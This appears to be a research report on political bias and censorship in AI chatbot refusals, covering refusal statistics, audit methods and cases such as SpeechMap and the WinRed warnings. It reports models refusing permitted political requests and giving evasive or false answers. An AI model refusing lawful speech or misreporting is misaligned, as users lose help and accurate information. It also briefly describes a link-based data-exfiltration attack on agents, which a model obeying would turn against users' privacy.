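| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models (versions of GPT and Llama 2) | 0–2.8% |

Pan and Xu considered whether differences in training text could explain why Chinese models refused more often than American ones. If so, Chinese models should refuse much less in English, since English text carries less of the Chinese government's influence. All the models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable or more cautious about everything.

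ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with the law causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less. The study is observational, and Pan and Xu don't claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models date from 2023.

Refusal rates understate the censorship, because some models answered with false or evasive information. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of these inaccuracies are probably ordinary errors.

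Liu and colleagues found similar evasion in newer models. When they repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected the request in 23% of their answers, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

Their results also show that Chinese models refuse requests to organise in support of the government more often than requests to express opposition to it (54% versus 42% across all three settings). Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors were more concerned with collective action than with complaints. The models' refusals show the same pattern, although the models also refuse many complaints. Misclassification doesn't seem to explain the refused complaints, because three of the four models recognised 95% of the critical opinions as involving no mobilisation when asked to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them.

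*InfoOps Bench* (July 2026) shows that the restrictions persist in later models. It compared how often models complied with requests to write about benign political claims and about claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests and 18% of the critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the critical requests, partly because its provider's filter blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts before the model could respond. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests (83%) than with the benign ones (70%).

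### Removing the politics from a prompt

A high refusal rate on political prompts could still reflect ordinary safety rules, since some of the prompts may ask for something harmful. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish safety refusals from political censorship. They built a dataset of 3,600 requests called Politically Sensitive Prompts (PSP). Half came from tweets censored in various countries and half from prompts considered sensitive in China, which a model had adapted to other countries.

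They then reduced each request to its topic. A request to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums, for example, became a question about whether the model could help with diplomatic strategies for Taiwan's recognition. This removes most of the potentially harmful instruction but keeps the subject. If a model still refuses, the subject itself is probably the trigger. Complete refusals fell in all seven models tested, including these four:

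| Model | Original requests | Topic only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |

The DeepSeek model kept nearly half of its refusals, while GPT-4o kept about a fifth and Llama 3.3 almost none. DeepSeek's refusals therefore seem to depend more on the subject, and less on what the user wanted to do with it, than the other models' refusals do. Qwen is also Chinese but kept only an eighth, so the results don't split neatly between Chinese models and the rest.

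The method has a serious weakness, because it changes the task as well as the political content. In the new prompts, Yadav and colleagues asked whether the model could answer questions about a topic, and a model can answer yes and then refuse the first real question. For Llama 3.1 8B, 87% of the replies to the new prompts were unusable. Yadav and colleagues also interpret the results inconsistently, treating a fall in refusals as a sign of censorship in one place and the remaining refusals as censorship in another. The second interpretation makes more sense, because refusals would also fall if the model had been refusing harmful instructions.

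They tried a second method on two small models. They left the prompt unchanged but mathematically erased the concept of politics from each model's internal representation of it. Refusals fell from 63% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% for OLMo 7B. This suggests that political content contributed to the refusals, but the erasure may also have damaged the models' ability to recognise harm. The same procedure left Llama Guard 3, a moderation filter, unable to classify anything.

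### Required censorship and drifting rules

When a Chinese model refuses to discuss a banned subject, the law may be meant to produce that unequal treatment, so a clearer rule wouldn't remove it. Nobody has identified a comparable law that requires American companies to shield the Thai or Cambodian monarchy from criticism by users abroad. If their models do so by applying a general rule about safety or sensitivity beyond its purpose, the developer could correct the rule without breaking any law.

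Models could come to shield some governments without anyone intending it. Many AI companies tell users not to break local laws, and a model trained to respect that condition might apply Thai law to everyone who mentions Thailand. Safety training might also teach a model to avoid "sensitive" subjects, a word that news reports use about some governments more than others. Nicolas Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

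Training text is another possible cause. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, the resulting model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. The researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. According to Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, they found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models. The study concerns the slant of answers, and the Board asked for flyers in English, so it shows how state media can affect a model but not why Claude or Gemini refused.

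When Osmonbekov asked for comment on the findings, Meta declined, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond.

Legally required censorship can also affect answers about other countries. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asian affairs, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities outside China. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messages in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. A country's relations with China made no difference, so the topic seems to have triggered the response.

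Both processes may affect the same model. In the Board's test, all 60 answers DeepSeek-V3.2 gave to opinion questions about China were favourable, as we might expect from a model built under Chinese rules. But it also refused to write a flyer against the Saudi government, citing Saudi law, the safety of protesters and "interference in sovereign states". Its refusal rate across all restrictive jurisdictions was only five points higher than those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, whose developers have no such legal duty.

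## When does an unequal rate show an unfair rule?

If a filter flags 30% of the posts by one party's supporters and 14% of the posts by the other's, it may be applying its rule unevenly, the first party's supporters may be breaking the rule more often, or both. The two rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a critic who alleges bias needs other evidence.

### When one side breaks the rule more often

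In this invented example, the same filter checks two sets of 1,000 posts. In each set, it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable posts.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 300 | 100 |
| Violations caught | 270 | 90 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 35 | 45 |
| Total flagged | 305 (30.5%) | 135 (13.5%) |

The filter flags posts in the first set more than twice as often as posts in the second, although its error rates are the same for both. The whole difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of posts in each set that break the rule.

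If *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of violations caught and *w* the false positive rate, the flag rate is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*. When *c* and *w* are the same for both sets, the gap between the flag rates is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*c* − *w*) = (0.3 − 0.1)(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.17

or 17 points. A better filter would make the gap wider. One that made no mistakes would flag 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 points. The formula also sets a limit, because *c* − *w* can't exceed 1. If the base rates differ by 20 points and the flag rates by 35, the filter's error rates must differ too.

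Authors in the second set could still complain that a third of the flags on their posts are mistakes (45 of 135), compared with 11% in the first set (35 of 305). As long as a filter sometimes flags acceptable posts, it can't equalise both this share of mistaken flags and the two error rates when the sets contain different proportions of rule-breaking posts. Two people who choose different measures of fairness can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same filter without either making a mistake.

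Equal flag rates can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose another filter flags 200 posts in each set, a rate of 20%. In the first set, it catches 200 of the 300 violations and flags no acceptable posts. In the second, it catches all 100 violations but also flags 100 acceptable posts. The flag rates are equal, but all the wrong flags are in the second set.

### Suspensions on Twitter

MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a 2024 *Nature* paper in which Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues applied the base-rate argument to social media. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them supporting Trump and half Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

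The researchers then examined the news links that each group had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By their ratings, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. Critics of earlier research had objected that fact-checkers might be biased, so the team also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced by party, and the result was similar. Conservatism also correlated with sharing lower-quality news in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

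A platform with a politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore probably have suspended more Trump supporters, but Twitter could have been biased as well. MIT Sloan describes the inequality as "not diagnostic of bias one way or the other". This is more accurate than the conclusion of David Rand, one of the researchers, that the higher suspension rate is "not evidence of bias on the part of tech companies". A link to an unreliable site isn't necessarily a violation, so the study doesn't show whether Twitter treated the same violation equally on both sides. Rand also cautions that these politically active users don't represent Americans in general.

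### Why matched prompts help

Matched prompts largely avoid the base-rate problem because the auditor controls the inputs. If an auditor tests a filter on 500 insults aimed at Democrats and the same 500 aimed at Republicans, neither set is ruder or contains more threats.

Real traffic has no such control because each side's users write their own posts, so researchers have to compare error rates on labelled posts, as Proebsting and colleagues did.

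Base rates can also affect a matched test indirectly, through what a model has learned. In another invented example, 30% of borderline requests about one group come from people who want to harass it, compared with 10% for a second group. An auditor sends the same request about each group, using a phrase that is three times as common in malicious requests as in innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of malice is

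(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) = 56%

for the first group and 25% for the second. A model that refuses whenever malice is more likely than not would decline only the request about the first group. It would be predicting accurately, with no preference between the groups.

The matched test would correctly detect that the name changed the response. Whether that is unfair depends on what the rule is for. A rule meant to stop malicious users gives the model a reason to treat the two requests differently, but a rule that prohibits certain content does not, because the content is the same. Because of what other people do, the model also refuses honest users who ask about the first group. Most of the policies described earlier define prohibited content, so the aim of stopping malicious users is usually a weak defence of a refusal gap.

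### Are the two requests equivalent?

Matched prompts are a good test for an unfair rule only if they are closely matched. Two opposing requests may differ in how false, hostile or dangerous they are, and a model could reasonably respond differently because of any of these differences.

Some pairs are clearly comparable, such as "Democrats are dishonest" and "Republicans are dishonest", which Rozado's method produces. Both are sweeping insults, and a rule against hateful content gives no reason to treat them differently, even though partisans may think one is truer than the other.

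Other pairs look balanced only at first. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 100 sensitive statements, including "How can I join the BLM movement?" and "How do I join ICE to help get rid of illegal immigrants?" BLM is Black Lives Matter, and ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency. The paper doesn't pair the two questions, but an auditor looking for a left-wing request and a right-wing one might. A conservative could call them equivalent because each asks how to join an organisation that the other side dislikes. A liberal could reply that only the second expresses hostility towards a group of people.

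The auditor could cut the second question to "How do I join ICE?" This removes the hostile phrase, but the organisations still differ, since one is a protest movement and the other is an employer whose officers arrest people. Shortening the question to make the pair more equal may also make it less like what users write.

Requests with identical wording can differ in danger, as with protest flyers about the kings of Thailand and Britain. Requests can also differ in whether the claims they involve are true. Rozado wants models to stay neutral on questions of value, such as abortion and the death penalty, but accepts that they may deny that vaccines cause autism because the evidence settles it. On that view, it isn't fair to compare a request for an essay blaming vaccines for autism with a request for one defending vaccines. But people disagree about which questions the evidence has settled.

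### Who decides?

An auditor can ask people from both sides to judge the pairs. X uses a similar method in its Community Notes programme. Users propose notes explaining why a post is misleading, and X publishes a note only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand used these ratings to test whether biased fact-checkers explained the earlier findings (*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, 2025). They analysed 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Posts by Republicans received 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of those rated helpful, or 2.3 times as many helpful notes as posts by Democrats. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample, so the gap isn't explained by a surplus of Republicans on X.

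The gap widened under the requirement for agreement. It should have narrowed if it had come from a surplus of Democratic volunteers. This is good evidence that the partisan difference isn't just a product of fact-checkers' politics. The exact ratio is less certain, partly because Renault and colleagues had to infer each author's party. The ratio fell to 1.7 when they used only one of their methods for inferring party.

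The method leaves most disputes unsettled. Only 9% of proposed notes were rated helpful, and on Joe Biden's posts, only 13 of 1,011 were. An audit that used only pairs accepted by both liberals and conservatives would be similarly hard to dismiss, but it would leave out many of the arguments that divide them most. They may also find it harder to agree on what is hateful than on what is misleading. Sap and colleagues found that people's politics affected which posts they considered racist or offensive.

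A reasonable compromise is to keep the disputed pairs but report them separately. If a refusal gap also appears among the agreed pairs, critics can't blame it on poor matching, but a gap that appears only among the disputed pairs may come from a real difference between the requests.

### Should every group get the same protection?

People who accept that two insults are equivalent may still disagree about whether a filter should treat them equally.

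Rozado argues against unequal treatment of groups by AI, calling it "a slippery slope" that in most cases conflicts with the values of liberal democracy. He includes groups that people partly choose to join, such as parties and religions. The best argument for this view is that a rule on conduct should depend on what the speaker did. If a filter's decision also depends on who the target is, somebody has to rank groups by how much protection they deserve, which is a political judgement. The ranking can also be wrong for some countries, because a group that is secure in one may be persecuted in another, and the filter often can't detect which country a text concerns.

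This isn't only a conservative position. Khorramrouz and Levy also treat unequal refusal rates as bias and call for guardrails that work equally well for everyone, even though the models they tested generally protected marginalised groups more. They think a model should refuse malicious requests about any group, and that refusing them for only some groups can reinforce stereotypes about the others.

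Supporters of extra protection reply that the same words can do different amounts of harm. An insult to a group whose members are often attacked in the street may frighten them or encourage an attacker, while the same insult to a secure majority may only annoy. On this view, a filter that treats both insults the same protects people unequally. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda defended a version of this position in 1989, arguing that the law should punish racist speech only if it targets a historically oppressed group.

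A separate argument is that party membership differs from race because people can leave a party, parties seek power over others, and voters need to be able to attack them. International human rights law gives political speech especially strong protection, and the Oversight Board applies the same principle to sharp criticism of public figures. OpenAI's hate category and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both reflect the distinction between party and race. Neither ranks races or religions by vulnerability, so they support weaker protection for parties but not protecting one race more than another.

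The two views disagree about some results and agree about others:

| What the filter does | Equal treatment | Extra protection for vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an insult to Muslims but not the same insult to Christians | Bias | Acceptable where Muslims face more violence |
| Flags an insult to a race but not the same insult to a party | Bias | Acceptable |
| Flags an insult to Democrats but not the same insult to Republicans | Bias | Bias |
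| Flags the same insult equally often for every group | Fair | May protect vulnerable groups too little |
| Wrongly flags more harmless text about Muslims than about Christians | Bias | Bias |

Much of the evidence on filters concerns demographic groups, so its meaning depends on whether the reader thinks some groups should get extra protection. The comparison between Democrats and Republicans avoids this problem, because neither party's supporters are an obvious candidate for extra protection. Someone could argue that contempt for Democrats is often a disguised attack on the minorities who vote for them, and a conservative could argue the same about Republicans and evangelical Christians. To catch such attacks, a filter could look for hostility to those groups themselves.

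Supporters of equal treatment also have to explain what counts as "the same insult". Comparisons to apes have long been used to insult Black people, but not accountants, so changing only the group named in a sentence can change what the rest of it means. This is less of a problem when comparing Democrats and Republicans, who attract many of the same insults.

### Does the test match the product?

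Most auditors send requests through a programming interface built for software developers, while most people use an app or website. Lipphardt and colleagues compared the programming interface with the public website in a paper for the 2026 volume of *Free and Open Communications on the Internet* (FOCI). In one week of October 2025, they sent their 100 statements to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both ways and saved one response each time. Judges then decided which of the two responses to each statement was more moderated, meaning more restricted or cautious.

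| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: programming interface more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: programming interface more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

The judge found no difference in the remaining cases. The percentages come from comparisons, so GPT-4o's 18% does not mean the websites moderated 18% of their responses.

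All three judges found the websites more restrictive on balance, but the evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. McNemar's test on GPT-4o's verdicts gives a p-value of 0.08 for Gemini and 0.37 for ChatGPT, so chance could explain both differences. The researchers' own verdicts show even smaller differences. Claude's verdicts show differences far larger than chance would explain, but Claude agreed with the researchers on only 14% of its ChatGPT verdicts. A separate classifier that labelled each response individually rated ChatGPT's website much more restrictive (86% against 26%) but Gemini's less restrictive (78% against 89%). Lipphardt and colleagues also didn't measure how much two responses from the same version would differ.

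The study has stronger evidence that the models behave differently on the website and through the programming interface than that the website is stricter. ChatGPT's responses were almost twice as long on the website, while Gemini's were about a quarter shorter. An audit through the programming interface may therefore not reflect what ordinary users see.

The effect on political comparisons is less clear because the study didn't compare left with right. If a website makes a model more cautious about both sides' requests by the same amount, both refusal rates rise but the gap between them stays the same. An extra filter that reacts to particular names could also change the gap. Auditors can check for this by repeating a sample of their pairs on the website, although Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter their prompts by hand because attempts to automate this failed.

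### The choice of topics

The size and direction of a result can change with the topic. On sexuality, GPT-4o judged Gemini's website more moderated than its programming interface seven times as often as it judged the opposite. On hate speech, the two verdicts were equally common. On miscellaneous subjects such as drugs and violence, GPT-4o more often judged the programming interface stricter. These ratios are rough because each category had only 20 statements, but a researcher who tested only one category could have reached a different conclusion from the paper's.

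The same can happen with political topics. Suppose a model refuses right-leaning requests 10 percentage points more often than left-leaning ones on immigration, and the reverse on policing. An audit with 80 pairs on immigration and 20 on policing would show a 6-point gap against the right, while an audit with those proportions reversed would show a 6-point gap against the left. Each figure would be correct for its mix of topics, so an auditor should publish the gap for each topic as well as the average.

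### Can a model explain its own refusal?

Models often give a reason when they refuse a request, but that reason is not proof of the rule behind the refusal. The Oversight Board warns that such reasons "are not a reliable explanation" of a model's behaviour. A model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its response, and the explanation can sound plausible even when it doesn't describe what caused the refusal.

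Some refusals contain so many reasons that it is hard to tell what caused them. When Claude Opus 4 declined to write a protest flyer, its response listed danger to individuals, the limits of its role, the risk of inflaming tension, and unpredictable uses. Any or none of these could have caused the refusal.

Auditors can test the reason a model gives for refusing. If the stated reason is that the model never criticises named leaders, it should also refuse to criticise Donald Trump. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed this test in the Board's study. Their failure shows that neither model followed the stated policy consistently, but not what caused the refusals. Even a model that passed might have refused for a different reason that covers the same cases.

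This also matters for accusations of bias. If a model refuses a conservative request and calls it "divisive", the word may come from a broad rule in its training, or the model may have learned that refusals often contain such words. Only a test that changed the rule could distinguish these explanations, and usually only the developer can run one.

### The WinRed warnings

In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users about links to the Republican fundraising platform WinRed but reportedly not about links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a glitch. The OECD recorded this as an AI incident because the warnings could affect political participation. Its description is an AI-generated summary that doesn't list the links users tried, so the contrast may be less clear than it sounds.

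*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which OpenAI published two months earlier, describes a likely source of the warnings. An attacker can trick a model into opening a web address that contains private information, such as the user's email address, and then read that information in the website's records. To prevent this, ChatGPT checks whether the exact web address appears in an independent index of public web pages. If it doesn't, ChatGPT may warn the user that the link is unverified and could contain information from the conversation.

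This rule doesn't mention parties or depend on whether a website is honest. It could still affect the parties unequally if more of one platform's links were missing from the index. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* describes one way this could happen. Some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then asks for confirmation before opening any of their links. This is only a possible explanation, because there is no evidence that WinRed had made such a request, and OpenAI may have written the help page after the incident.

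A matched test could distinguish a biased rule from a neutral one with unequal effects. An auditor would need links to both WinRed and ActBlue, with some for each platform that are in the index and some that aren't. Under the neutral rule, ChatGPT would warn about the missing links on either platform and accept the others. If it warned about indexed WinRed links but accepted the equivalent ActBlue links, the index could not explain the difference. The auditor would then have to look for a fault affecting WinRed or a rule that disadvantaged it.

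The same two platforms were already the subject of a dispute about email. In 2025, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission asked Google why Gmail was blocking Republican messages while allegedly letting similar Democratic ones through. Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) reported that, according to experts who track spam, WinRed's emails were blocked more often because WinRed sent them more like a spammer would. In late July 2025, emails with WinRed links reached spam traps, addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail, about four times as often as those with ActBlue links.

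The spam traps provide evidence about the senders that doesn't depend on Gmail's filter, so the base-rate explanation is much stronger than if Google had simply asserted it. Even so, sender behaviour may not explain everything. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, used more than a hundred accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo to subscribe to candidates' emails during the 2020 election, and found that different services favoured different sides. If sender behaviour were the only cause, we would expect the services to lean the same way, unless they measured spam very differently.

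An unequal effect can do harm even when its explanation is neutral, since a safety warning may put donors off whatever caused it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* accepts that Gmail's best defence is that its filter responded to the senders' behaviour, but argues that even then a few companies would have too much unaccountable power over political communication. This concern is reasonable. A company can correct a biased rule by changing it, but if the rule is neutral, the company may instead need to check for one-sided effects before an election and give campaigns a quick way to appeal.

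### A short test for any audit

A reader can assess a claim of political bias by asking these questions:

1. Did the researchers control the requests or posts? If they counted what happened to real users, they need to compare error rates, because flag rates alone may reflect different behaviour.
2. Would people on both sides accept that the pairs are equally false, hostile and dangerous? If not, the gap should also appear among the pairs that they do accept.
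3. Would the result still count as bias for someone who believes that vulnerable groups deserve extra protection? A gap between two mainstream parties usually would, while a gap between two religions might not.
4. Does the result hold in the product that people use, across different topics, and with other graders, thresholds and descriptions of the user?
5. Is there evidence of the cause besides the model's own explanation? Without it, a well-matched audit can show that a system treats two sides unequally, but not that a biased rule is responsible.

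## Have the differences shrunk, and what changed them?

Several leading models refuse far fewer political requests than they did in early 2024. It's unclear whether they also treat the two sides more equally, because the main projects that track models over time report refusals by company or topic, not by political side.

### Repeating the 2024 test

In February 2024, the think tank The Future of Free Speech asked six chatbots to write controversial but lawful material. In an excerpt on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, it reported that most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, and that they were generally willing to argue only one side of an issue. It based the second claim on anecdotal evidence, not on separate refusal rates for each side.

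When the researchers repeated the exercise in April 2025, they found that some models had become more open. They ran a larger version that August and September for the review by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. It had 64 prompts, of which 24 asked for the arguments behind a position and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The first four columns of this table show how often the models of three companies did what the user asked in 2024 and in late 2025:

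| Company | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Largest possible refusal gap on posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% → 100% | 0% → 58% | 36% → 73% | 0 → 85 points |
| Google | 70% → 100% | 33% → 85% | 46% → 91% | 66 → 30 points |
| OpenAI | 100% → 100% | 56% → 68% | 71% → 80% | 88 → 65 points |

All three companies improved. The researchers used more prompts in 2025, but the mix of arguments and posts stayed about the same, so the mix doesn't explain the improvement. They counted a response that contradicted the request as a refusal, so a model couldn't have improved its 2025 score just by redirecting users. They sent each prompt only once, which makes small differences unreliable, but most of these differences are large.

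The last column is a calculation, not a result from the study. It assumes that half of the posts argued for each side, and it shows the largest possible gap in refusal rates between the two sides. In 2024, Anthropic's model refused every Facebook post, so it treated both sides identically. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 17 of the 40 posts. The gap would have been 5 percentage points if those refusals had been split nine to eight, and 85 if all 17 had been on the same side.

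In a balanced test, the gap in refusal rates between the two sides can't exceed twice the overall refusal rate or twice the overall acceptance rate. A model that refuses nearly everything therefore has a small gap, which can grow as the model becomes more helpful.

When a model already refuses few prompts, refusing even fewer limits how much its refusal rates can differ between left and right. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. If the prompts were split evenly between left and right, the largest possible gap, with every refusal on one side, fell from 14 points to less than 4. But Llama 4 refused 9% of the requests in Anthropic's later test, so the limit depends on the prompts.

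No one appears to have tested whether the gap itself has narrowed, which would require sending the same opposing requests to old and new models and publishing the refusal rate for each side. Phan and colleagues came closest, but they scored how evenly the models presented each pair of subjects. That score rose between two OpenAI models and fell between two Anthropic ones. The data support the claim that refusals fell at several companies, but not that the refusal gap between left and right narrowed.

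### SpeechMap's rankings

A pseudonymous developer called xlr8harder launched SpeechMap in 2025 to compare what models will write, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. The project asks each model for about 2,100 pieces of contentious speech, such as criticism of governments and controversial moral arguments. A grader model labels each response as complete, evasive or a denial, and each tested model's score is the share of its responses labeled complete. Of 569,000 responses from 269 models, about 64% were complete, 28% denials and 7% evasive.

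SpeechMap also ranks companies by a six-month moving average that gives the most weight to their newest models. In the first ranking, xAI came first of 19 companies, Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th.

Mistral had overtaken xAI by the next major update, in the first half of 2026. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering but only 62.6% when it didn't, so a user's chance of a refusal depended heavily on the mode. SpeechMap suggests that xAI may have adjusted the model's behaviour only in reasoning mode.

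In the same update, SpeechMap replaced its grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to save money. It relabeled the old responses with the new grader so scores before and after the switch would be comparable. About 5% of the labels changed, mostly between "complete" and "evasive", but the overall share of complete responses moved by only 0.14 percentage points.

The update affected some companies more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9% to 29.0% even though its responses hadn't changed, and Anthropic dropped from 19th to 20th. The drop doesn't appear to reflect bias against a competitor by xAI's model, since one of Google's Gemma models lost even more, some of Alibaba's gained, and xAI lost first place in the same update. A more likely explanation is that the evasive category is hard to judge. When SpeechMap tested possible graders on a sample of 400 responses,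 most agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time.

SpeechMap's results also suggest that refusals have not declined steadily. All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test* reported that, when GPT-4.1 was OpenAI's newest series, the data showed OpenAI's models avoiding political prompts more over time. GPT-4.1 answered slightly more of these prompts than the models just before it, but fewer than some earlier ones.

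SpeechMap doesn't compare political sides in its scores, but it publishes all its data, so other researchers could label the requests by side and calculate the gap for each model and release date.

### The Grok 4 Fast retest

SpeechMap recorded one unusually clear case of a company changing its refusal rate. When xAI released Grok 4 Fast, the model scored about 78%, well below the 90% or more that was typical for xAI. After SpeechMap published the result, xAI changed the model's system prompt and asked for a retest:

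| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.5% | 94.1% |
| Non-reasoning | 77.9% | 97.9% |

The reasoning version completed about 350 more of the requests, far too many to be due to chance. As far as SpeechMap reports, xAI changed only the system prompt, so this is much stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison between two different models. It shows that a company can remove most of a model's refusals by rewriting its system prompt, without retraining it.

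Greene and Shapiro had inferred something similar from their redirection results. They argue that the big commercial models probably learn from much the same text, so the differences between them must come largely from companies' choices. That argument is weaker because the companies don't disclose their training data, but the Grok case shows that one choice by a company can be enough to produce a difference.

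Developers can reverse a change to a system prompt as easily as they made it, and a change can also introduce a slant. In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, Grok began making unprompted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

### Tracking refusals every two weeks

A model can also change after its release without any announcement. Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to detect this. They took 401 social issues from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 subjects that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet. They then collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about these 421 topics. From the summer of 2025, AI Watchman asked each model to repeat every page about once every two weeks, and ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter weekly. These were the shares of pages refused or flagged:

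| System | All topics | Topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But much of the improvement may have little to do with sensitive subjects. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the page in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 did so in 5.2%. Without those refusals, the refusal rates are almost the same, at about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5.

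Length may not be why GPT-4.1 refused, and GPT-5 may have replaced some refusals with less obvious ones. GPT-5 sometimes offered a "neutral" summary or a version with parts removed, and Dai and colleagues didn't count responses toward the refusal rate if they withheld the text without openly refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers instead of refusing outright, so counting refusals will tend to overstate how much more permissive it is.

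### Sudden changes on Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to pressure over the war in Gaza, but have no direct evidence. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the increase may have involved only about four pages.

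In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. The increase came from two pages, "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion", and the refusals mentioned dangerous procedures and medical dosages. GPT-4.1's rate rose to 30% about a week later. Texas legislators had just passed a bill that let private citizens sue distributors of abortion medication. OpenAI announced no policy change, and the timing could be a coincidence.

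To check whether chance explained the increase, the researchers sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds.

These repeats show that GPT-4.1 consistently tended to refuse to reproduce some abortion pages in September. They are weaker evidence that its behavior had changed, because the researchers had sent each page only once in each earlier round, and the model's responses often varied between rounds. Over the whole period, it refused 173 pages in some rounds and reproduced them in others, more than the about 120 pages it refused in an average round. Dai and colleagues still conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased.

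Better evidence would be expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that running the system weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees, and that repeating each prompt enough times to measure the randomness could cost a hundred times as much.

### Why neutral text can't reveal a viewpoint gap

Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its pages are meant to be neutral and rarely contain insults or advocacy. If a model refuses to repeat a page, the cause is more likely to be the topic or some detail on the page than the tone. This makes the method good at finding sensitive topics, but it can't show whether a model favours one side.

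A Wikipedia page on abortion describes both supporters' and opponents' views, so a refusal withholds the same text from everyone. GPT-4.1 refused pages on the anti-abortion movement as well as on abortion. Only paired requests for opposing speeches could show whether the model treats the two sides differently.

Among American political figures, GPT-4.1 refused pages about Joe Biden most often, followed by those about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The pages differ in length, in how recent their events are, and in how much violence they describe, so this ranking doesn't by itself show bias against Democrats. For example, OpenAI's filter flagged an account of the car accident that killed Biden's first wife and their daughter.

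### OpenAI's promise of neutrality

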